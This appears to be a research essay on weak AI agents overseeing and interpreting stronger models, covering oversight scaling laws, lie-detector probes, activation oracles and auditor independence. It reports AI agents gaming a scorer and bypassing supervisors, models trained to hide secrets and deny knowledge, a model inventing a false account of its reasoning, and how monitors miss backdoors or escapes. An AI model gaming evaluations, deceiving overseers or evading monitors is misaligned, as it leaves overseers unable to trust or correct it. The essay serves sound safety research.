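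The researchers here were far more capable than both of the models they experimented on, so the 0.97 isn't a success for a weak investigator. It does show how useful a weak model's labels can be when combined with the strong model's own activations. One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.75, checks whether each weak label can be predicted from the strong model's activations and whether examples with similar activations share a label. It then trains the student on the half of the examples that score best on these and two related measures.

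A weak agent could use the same check on its own judgements. If it labels a target's replies as honest or dishonest, and one reply has a different label from all the replies with similar activations, the agent should look at that reply again. The check requires only arithmetic, but it can't catch a mistake the agent makes consistently.

The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them learn a correct label by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On coding tasks, they ran the programs to find out which ones worked, bypassing both the supervisor and the student. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

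Wen and colleagues chose the problem partly because it has an objective score. In August 2026, Anthropic extended the approach by having Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures. Anthropic (2026) describes this research as comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark score shows whether a fix works, without relying on a fallible person's judgment. Interpretation is only partly like this, because an experiment can show whether a description predicts a neuron's activations, but not whether the agent has overlooked something more important.

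### A report has no student behind it

In the worked case, people who use the student get answers that are 75% correct, but anyone who reads the supervisor's labels directly still gets 60%. A weak agent's report is like those labels because a developer reads it directly and has to decide what to believe. The developer may catch some mistakes but, unlike the student, doesn't already represent the right answer, which is why the investigation is needed.

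The form of the answers differs too. Burns and colleagues turned each language benchmark into a choice between two answers, so a student that disagreed with a label had only one other answer to give. An investigator's description of a feature, however, could be almost any sentence, and the most serious fault in a report may be something it leaves out. A student can improve on its teacher's answers only for questions the teacher addressed. Chess puzzles, which require a move rather than a yes or no, gave weaker results than the language benchmarks, although the two also differ in many other ways.

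Burns and colleagues also caution that their student models had probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. But very little text explains what a particular model's features mean, and none could describe a new model's features before that model existed.

EleutherAI points out that even if a strong model generalises as intended, people would need a more reliable signal than the weak supervisor to confirm it. A weak investigator often has such a signal because it can run the target and see whether a prediction holds, whereas the small supervisors in these experiments had no way to test their labels.

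### Training the target on a weak agent's descriptions

The comparison with weak-to-strong training works better if a copy of the target learns from the weak agent's descriptions. The copy is then the student, and it learns to describe its own activations. It might be an unusually good student if models have privileged access to their own internals.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, ran an experiment close to this. Like Li and colleagues, they inserted a feature's direction into a prompt and asked the model what it meant, but they left the model itself unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts the direction into a form the model can read. The simplest version is

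$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $h$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a list of numbers that is the same for every feature. The training data were existing feature labels written by a language model.

Pepper and colleagues tested each description by having a model write texts that fitted it and measuring how many activated the feature. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on features that the adapter hadn't seen. The adapter for this model also includes a small extra term that treats some directions differently from others.

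| Source of the description | Texts that activated the feature (%) |
|---|---|
| The model without training | 48.1 |
| Existing label | 50.0 |
| Existing label and five paraphrases of it | 60.4 |
| The model with the trained adapter | 69.7 |

The student adapter scored 20 points higher than the labels it was trained on. But each method could offer six candidate descriptions, and the adapter had an advantage because its six differed from one another. Rewording the existing label to give it similar variety raised its score to 60.4%, so 9 points is a fairer estimate of the gain from training than 20.

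Some individual improvements were large. One feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and only 2% of the texts written from that label activated it. The adapter's descriptions mentioned event listeners and callback functions, which are pieces of code that run when something happens, and 98% to 100% of the texts written from those descriptions activated the feature.

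Pepper and colleagues explain that a rule fitted to thousands of these noisy labels can be more accurate than any one of them, just as a line through scattered points can be closer to the truth than the points. So the kind of mistake a weak agent makes matters a great deal. If it mislabels one feature in ten because it happened to see unrepresentative passages, training will probably smooth out most of the errors. If it describes every feature for a class of organic compounds as "chemistry", the copy will probably learn to write "chemistry" too, even if it can tell the compounds apart. The study includes a harmless example of this, in which an adapter trained on labels in capital letters wrote its own descriptions in capitals.

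Such training might also work for things the weak agent never labelled. Llama 3.1 8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on activations for ordinary encyclopedia topics and used it to read the model's activations on 500 questions like this one. At least one of the adapter's descriptions named the unmentioned intermediate answer, such as Plato, for 91% of the questions, compared with 56% without training. A weak agent could therefore label the activations it understands and let the copy describe the rest.

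However, the 91% overstates how well the method works. Pepper and colleagues collected descriptions at every layer and every word, and they already knew which name to look for. Even on questions where both the trained and untrained versions succeeded, only about 4% of the trained version's descriptions contained the name. An investigator who had never heard of Plato would have to pick that name out from all the others.

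The study doesn't show how weak the labeller can be, because Pepper and colleagues used ready-made labels and didn't vary the model that wrote them. A model may also use a concept it can't describe, and training on descriptions wouldn't help if none of them were close to accurate. The descriptions now come from a model as capable as the target, so the weak agent has to test them rather than trust them.

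Weak labels might also help indirectly. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on correct labels to read the answer to a language task from a model's final activations, and it was right 72% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, so the weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read even though many of them were wrong. However, an investigator using this method would be studying an altered copy of the target and would have to check that the findings also hold for the original.

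### Weak judges of strong debaters

A weak model could learn about a strong one by listening to strong models argue, rather than working unaided. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with models that are now old. In a debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers to a question. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, right or wrong, while the judge questioned it. The weaker judges were Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

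Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did not always do better with debate than alone. When the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and Gemma 7B did worse than it did alone. A judge apparently needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a stronger model's arguments.

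All the judges, including Gemma 7B, did best when they could read the article. For an interpretability agent, the equivalent of the article is the target model. An agent that can run a decisive experiment should probably do so rather than ask a stronger model what the result would mean. The comparison is imperfect because articles are in plain English and activations aren't, so a weak agent may need help to read the evidence at all.

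Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions where both sides had the same information, but judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges noticed a wrong choice much more often, though they also rejected correct choices more often. A weak agent that needs a stronger model's opinion about a target might therefore do better to hear two models defend rival hypotheses than to consult one. The study didn't include debates about a model's internals, where the judge could also settle some disputes by experiment.

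### How far behind can an overseer fall?

Kenton and colleagues compared a handful of judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to express the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets a rating in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

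$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the Guard's rating and $E_H$ is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues relate them to general capability, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models based on people's votes. They propose that skill rises with general capability only between two levels. Below the lower level, a model can't play the game at all, and above the higher one, it already plays as well as anyone can.

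Suppose that in some game the rising part runs from 1,000 to 1,300 general points, and each general point adds one point of skill. A Guard at 1,000 facing a Houdini at 1,300 is 300 points less skilled and wins 15% of the time. A Guard at 1,300 facing a Houdini at 1,700 is further behind in general capability but wins half the time, because both are on the upper plateau. Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 and try to reach 21. A player who knows to stop at 16 can win from there, however capable the opponent is.

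The argument for a fixed threshold is, in effect, that agents stop getting better at working out what one neuron does beyond some level of capability, and that a weak agent can reach that level. The level is probably much higher for designing an investigation of an unfamiliar behaviour, if there is one.

Engels and colleagues then tested four more realistic games and estimated how well nested oversight would work in each. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The estimates are for a gap of 400 general points between the first Guard and the final Houdini, using the best number of steps.

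| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5 |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 |

At this gap, the estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, even though it is much the highest, because a judge who picked a side at random would win half of the time. More encouragingly, stronger debaters weren't harder to judge, presumably because improvements on the two sides cancel out. More capable judges did better.

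Splitting a capability gap into smaller steps doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general capability are evenly matched, and skill rises point for point with general capability. A single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game favours Guards by 400 points at equal capability, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and both smaller steps succeed 58% of the time. A chain of investigators, each slightly stronger than the last, would therefore help only if interpreting a model is easier than defeating the interpretation.

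Backdoor Code gives a little evidence that a target's extra capability may help it more with building something complicated than with hiding it. Stronger Houdinis won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no worse at spotting working backdoors when more capable models had written them. However, these backdoors were often obvious to people, and the Houdinis deceived only because a prompt told them to. The percentages shouldn't be applied to interpretation, where nobody has made the equivalent measurements.

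### A lie detector that worked better on larger models

One study of weak overseers does read the target's internals, using a linear probe, which is about the simplest tool for doing so. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained the probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely a reply is to be deceptive. They then used it while preparing data to train the same model. Replies that the probe flagged went to a careful simulated reviewer, and the rest went to a cheap simulated reviewer who was easy to fool. The cheap reviewer preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the careful one preferred a flagged lie only about 12% of the time.

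With the probe set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The probe has almost no ability of its own, but it did no worse as the target model grew.

Better probe accuracy explains only part of this trend, because the probe distinguished lies from honest replies almost perfectly at every size and had little room to improve. Hollinsworth and colleagues found two other predictors of undetected deception, which were about equally strong in most of their experiments. One was how strongly the reward model, which scores replies during training, had learned to prefer undetected lies. The other was how often the model deceived before the final stage of training, which larger models did less. Some of the improvement therefore came from the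 larger models' behaviour, and might not occur with a model that had its own reasons to deceive.

The trend was also robust only when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, and the 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. More importantly, training the probe required correctly labeled examples of lies. These were easy to get because each prompt contained the facts that the lie concealed, so anyone who read the conversation could identify the lie. In one conversation, an assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked but tells her only that her protest is going well. A weak agent couldn't correctly label a false claim about a subject it doesn't understand.

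The probe's training data also had to resemble the replies it would check. In their summary of the work, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that when set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on similar conversations wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama replies, while probes trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, a probe from another dataset flagged more than 30% of honest replies, which would return much of the work to the careful reviewer. A weak agent that trains a probe on simple lies and applies it to a new kind of conversation could wrongly flag many honest replies.

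### Which lessons carry over to interpretation?

The performance gap recovered (PGR) by students doesn't measure how accurate a weak investigator's report will be. Researchers could compute a version of PGR for interpretation. For example, they could have Llama 3.1 8B describe features of the 70-billion-parameter model, then train one copy of the larger model on those descriptions and another on the best descriptions available. All three models would then describe new features, and their descriptions would be given the same tests. A high PGR would be a reason to use the weak agent's descriptions as training data and to rely on the student's tested descriptions.

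The experiments on judges and probes are more directly relevant, because they have no student to correct the overseer's mistakes. They suggest giving a weak agent evidence it can check for itself, and simple tools that draw on what the target already represents. But in all of these studies, the overseer was given the question. The supervisors labelled examples of a known task, the judges chose between two answers, and people had already decided that the probe should detect lies. The research offers much less support for a weak agent that has to work out what to ask about a stronger model.

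## Does keeping the agent weak make its findings more trustworthy?

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, has given one reason to trust a weak overseer. In an online discussion of Transluce's plans, Steinhardt pointed out that overseers can have far fewer parameters than frontier systems, which makes them less likely to have strange emergent properties. To get from this remark to the conclusion that a weak agent's findings deserve more trust, the argument needs roughly four premises:

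1. A smaller model is less likely to have developed aims that its developers didn't intend.
2. If it has such aims, it is less able to construct a false report that survives checking.
3. People can test a small or old model more thoroughly than a new frontier model.
4. Deliberate deception is the main reason to distrust an investigator's report.

The second premise is plausible, and so is the third for a model that people have used for a year or more. The other two are much easier to dispute.

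### Small models can hide things too

*Activation Oracles* describes several small models trained to conceal something. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B give hints about a secret word without saying it. Others assume that the user is a man or a woman, adjust their answers accordingly, and deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers also trained six models of 8 or 9 billion parameters to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. One of the six showed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

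People put these behaviours in the models on purpose, so the examples don't show how often a small model develops bad aims by accident. They do show that researchers still need to examine an agent even when it has few parameters.

If another AI system carries out that examination, somebody has to examine that system too. A contributor to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because each system is considered safe on the grounds that its assistant was safe, but nobody has established that the first assistant was. A weak agent could be that first assistant if people could confirm it was safe without AI help. This is probably the best reason to keep an agent weak, but an agent simple enough for people to check this way might be too weak to learn much about a frontier model.

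### Honest mistakes and lies

A weak agent will usually make more honest mistakes. Engels and colleagues found that more capable overseers generally did better, at least until their performance on a task levelled off. Whether the extra mistakes outweigh the lower risk of deception depends on how well people can check the agent's reports.

Suppose 5% of a strong agent's reports are wrong by mistake and 2% are deliberately misleading, while for a weak agent the rates are 20% and 0.1%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Without any checks, 7% of the strong agent's reports mislead people, compared with 20.1% of the weak agent's. If checks catch nine out of ten honest mistakes but none of the lies, those rates fall to 2.5% for the strong agent and 2.1% for the weak one.

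So a weak agent's findings are more trustworthy than a strong agent's only if the checks on them are good. Counting reports also understates the harm from lies, since a dishonest agent would save its lies for the findings that matter most.

### Targets that notice the investigation

A capable target may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Any investigator faces this problem, but a weak agent will probably write less realistic scenarios, which are easier to recognise as tests.

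It may also get harder to learn about models by watching them. In *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about five sources of evidence, including models' behaviour, written reasoning and activations. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

How developers use the findings also matters. If they keep training a target until the agent stops finding faults, the target may simply learn to evade the agent, and a weak agent is easier to evade. Using the agent only for audits gives the target less opportunity to adapt.

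This makes activations more attractive as evidence, since a target may have less control over them than over what it writes. But a weak agent usually needs a tool to read activations, and many of the best tools are copies of the target.

### Tools made from the target

Activation oracles are usually copies of this kind. Like the explainers that Li and colleagues trained, an oracle receives activations along with a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, researchers add one of the target's activations at each of several placeholder tokens in the prompt:

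$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation from the target. The fraction scales $v_i$ to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i\rVert$ makes it as long as $h_i$.

The oracle then trains on about a million examples, made up of questions about the target's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is very little compared with the compute used to create either model.

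On four auditing tasks, the oracles did at least as well as earlier tools that read a model's internals, but they could still be wrong most of the time. On the secret-word game, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool of this kind. The oracles also often answer when they have little evidence, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reduced these problems with better training questions and activations from several layers, but its oracles still often gave made-up answers. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the paper's version of the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. A weak agent could easily apply this filter,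 though it would discard many correct answers.

Predictive Concept Decoders make a tool's answers easier to check. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one at Transluce for Llama 3.1 8B. Its encoder turns each activation $a$ into a short list of concepts:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The part in brackets gives a score to each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into an activation. The decoder, which starts as a copy of the target, receives these reduced activations and a question. Since the encoder never receives the question, it has to pick out concepts useful for many questions.

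The researchers trained both parts together on web text, with the decoder using the concepts in the preceding words to predict what came next. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users.

In one test, Llama had to find a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the user supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut far more often. However, the decoder did best when the researchers removed its 16-concept limit, and without that limit nobody can trace its answers to a short list of concepts.

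The concepts can support a surprising answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder mentioned legal liability. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might not be specific to harmful requests. A weak agent could check this by running harmless requests and seeing whether the concept is active on them too.

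The evidence is better for Llama's error of treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates and times in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

A weak agent that relies on an oracle or a decoder of this kind trusts a model as capable as the target. In the experiments with secret words, researchers could build the oracle from the ordinary version of Gemma and use it to read the altered ones. A new frontier model whose bad aims arose during its main training might have no ordinary version, and an oracle built from a copy of it could start with the same aims. These experiments don't test whether such an oracle would hide the original's aims, but a tool can also mislead an agent without having any aims.

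### An oracle that learned not to read

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva found a failure of this kind. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game with "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", then trained oracles on activations from these versions. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse, rather than better, at finding "leaf".

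| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word (%) | Named the word or something close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 94 | 99 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

These results are for models that willingly gave hints and whose only extra training was the game. With models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

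The information did reach the oracle, since a linear probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. But the word faded in the later layers, before the oracle wrote its answer. Removing the oracle's extra weights from layers 18 to 23 restored it the most. The blind spot was also specific. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

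A likely explanation is that the word was present throughout the oracle's training, but the training questions weren't about it, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. An oracle might overlook an unwanted aim in the same way if the aim influenced everything the target did.

The study covers one model and five words, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere, but a weak agent would have trouble noticing it. Testing the oracle on other concepts wouldn't help much, because it can still read those. Repeating the question might not help either, since the affected oracles were often confident in the wrong word.

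Using a smaller reader might not solve the problem. All these oracles started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B and differed only in the activations they trained on, so they didn't inherit the blind spot from a secret-keeping model. An unrelated small model could acquire the same blind spot if it trained on the same activations. A better safeguard is to compare the oracle with one trained on an earlier version of the target, or with a tool that needs no training.

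### Retrieval instead of a trained reader

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026, University of Maryland) introduces HARP, a tool of the second kind. Its database holds 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it, from running Gemma 2 9B on about 3,900 documents. An agent receives a new activation, without the text that produced it, and searches the database for the most similar ones.

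If the passages it finds are mostly about music, the agent averages their activations to get a direction $u$ for music, scaled to a length of 1. It then removes that direction from the original activation $a$:

$$a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u$$

For example, if $a$ is (5, 10) and $u$ is (0.8, 0.6), then $u \cdot a$ is 10 and $a'$ is (−3, 4), which has no music component. The agent searches again with $a'$. If passages about record sales replace the passages about music, the agent has confirmed one theme and found another. It can also write sentences with and without a concept, run Gemma on them, and use the difference between the two average activations as a simple probe.

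The table compares HARP with an activation oracle and with features from a sparse autoencoder. In the first two rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Finding a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

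The oracle's 80% isn't comparable with the 21% in the original study, because Balasubramanian and Feizi used different prompts and activations and accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame". On this task HARP made only one search, so looking up similar activations was enough to achieve most of what the oracle did. HARP also found more of the main ideas in Wikipedia paragraphs and summaries of US bills than either of the other methods.

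HARP's agent was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. OpenAI hasn't published its size, but it is probably more capable than the target, Gemma 2 9B, so this is another case of a stronger agent investigating a weaker model. The gap is much smaller than in most of the other experiments, though. The agent mostly followed instructions that people had written for each task, so a less capable agent might manage the same steps if it could recognise what the passages had in common.

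The method did badly on the bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to the database. They could fix this easily because they knew what was missing, but an agent studying an unfamiliar concept wouldn't know which documents to add. The tools also can't represent a computation that spans several layers, or a concept that doesn't correspond to a direction or a small group of directions.

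HARP keeps a record of its searches and calculations, so other people can repeat them. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that this lets people use powerful language models for interpretability without trusting the models. Transluce has a similar aim for its planned oversight models. Users would run the code behind a finding themselves.

If anyone can check the evidence, it matters less who collected it, and a strong agent would probably collect better evidence. This is a serious challenge to the case for weak agents. But people can check only what the agent reports. A dishonest agent could follow up the theme of music and ignore a more worrying one in the same search results. Someone would have to repeat the search or read the full results to notice.

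### Shared parts and shared mistakes

An agent can also miss a problem because it has the same weaknesses as the target. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the target, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if it ran on the target's own model.

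If the target overlooks a fault with probability $p_A$ and the auditor overlooks it with probability $p_B$, the probability that both do is

$$p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each overlooks 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook 1%. If their mistakes are perfectly correlated, both overlook 10%, and the auditor adds nothing.

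*SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation between mistakes made by AI judges of product data for online shops. It averaged 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. The table applies these figures to a target that overlooks 10% of the faults in its own work. The agents' miss rates are invented, and mistakes in an audit may be more or less correlated than mistakes about products.

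| Agent | Faults the agent overlooks | Correlation with the target | Faults both overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, same family | 10% | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Strong, different family | 10% | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Weak, same family | 20% | 0.53 | 8.4% |
| Weak, different family | 20% | 0.34 | 6.1% |

A weak agent from a different family does almost as well here as a strong agent from the target's family, although it misses twice as many faults. Its advantage comes from being unrelated to the target, and a strong unrelated agent does better than either. Weakness itself might help a little, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

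A small model from the target's family could be too lenient towards it as well as too similar to it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of open models and found that each favoured answers from its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Adding more agents helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Ten copies of one weak agent would probably provide even less.

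An agent can also share a data path, the software that delivers the evidence, with its target. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a checking tool that stopped reading each web page after about 8.4 million bytes. Its records were authentic, but some covered only the beginning of a page. If the software that records a target's activations cut off long conversations in the same way, every agent that used it would miss everything after the cutoff, however independent the agents were otherwise.

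Independence involves a tradeoff in interpretability that it doesn't in ordinary auditing, because the models that need the least translation to read a target's activations are also the most likely to share the target's mistakes. HARP partly avoids this tradeoff because its agent reads ordinary text while a search program handles the activations.

### Choosing between three kinds of investigator

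Developers investigating a new model could use a weak agent with simple tools, a weak agent with a tool made from the target, or an agent as strong as the target.

| Investigator | Main costs | Most worrying failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent with simple tools | Running the target on many texts, several steps for each question, and people's time to write procedures | It doesn't recognise a concept, or the tools can't represent it |
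| Weak agent with a tool made from the target | Training a copy of the target for each new model, then running it for every question | The tool invents an answer or has a blind spot, and the agent believes it |
| Agent as strong as the target | Every step costs about as much as running the target, and people have to check the work | It leaves out a finding on purpose, or shares the target's mistakes |

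The weak agent with simple tools looks like the best choice for a question you can state in advance, such as whether a model has inferred the user's gender. HARP did slightly better than the oracle on that question, and people can repeat all of its steps. Bauer and colleagues also found that extra training on narrow tasks didn't make their oracles better than linear probes.

Open-ended questions are harder because they don't specify what to look for. An oracle or a strong agent is more useful here as a source of hypotheses, which the weak agent can test by searching stored activations or rerunning the target. A false hypothesis wastes only some time, but a missing one is more dangerous because the weak agent can't test it. Developers could reduce that risk by collecting hypotheses from models of different families and from oracles trained on earlier versions of the target. They could also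 let the weak agent run some searches of its own before it sees any of these hypotheses.
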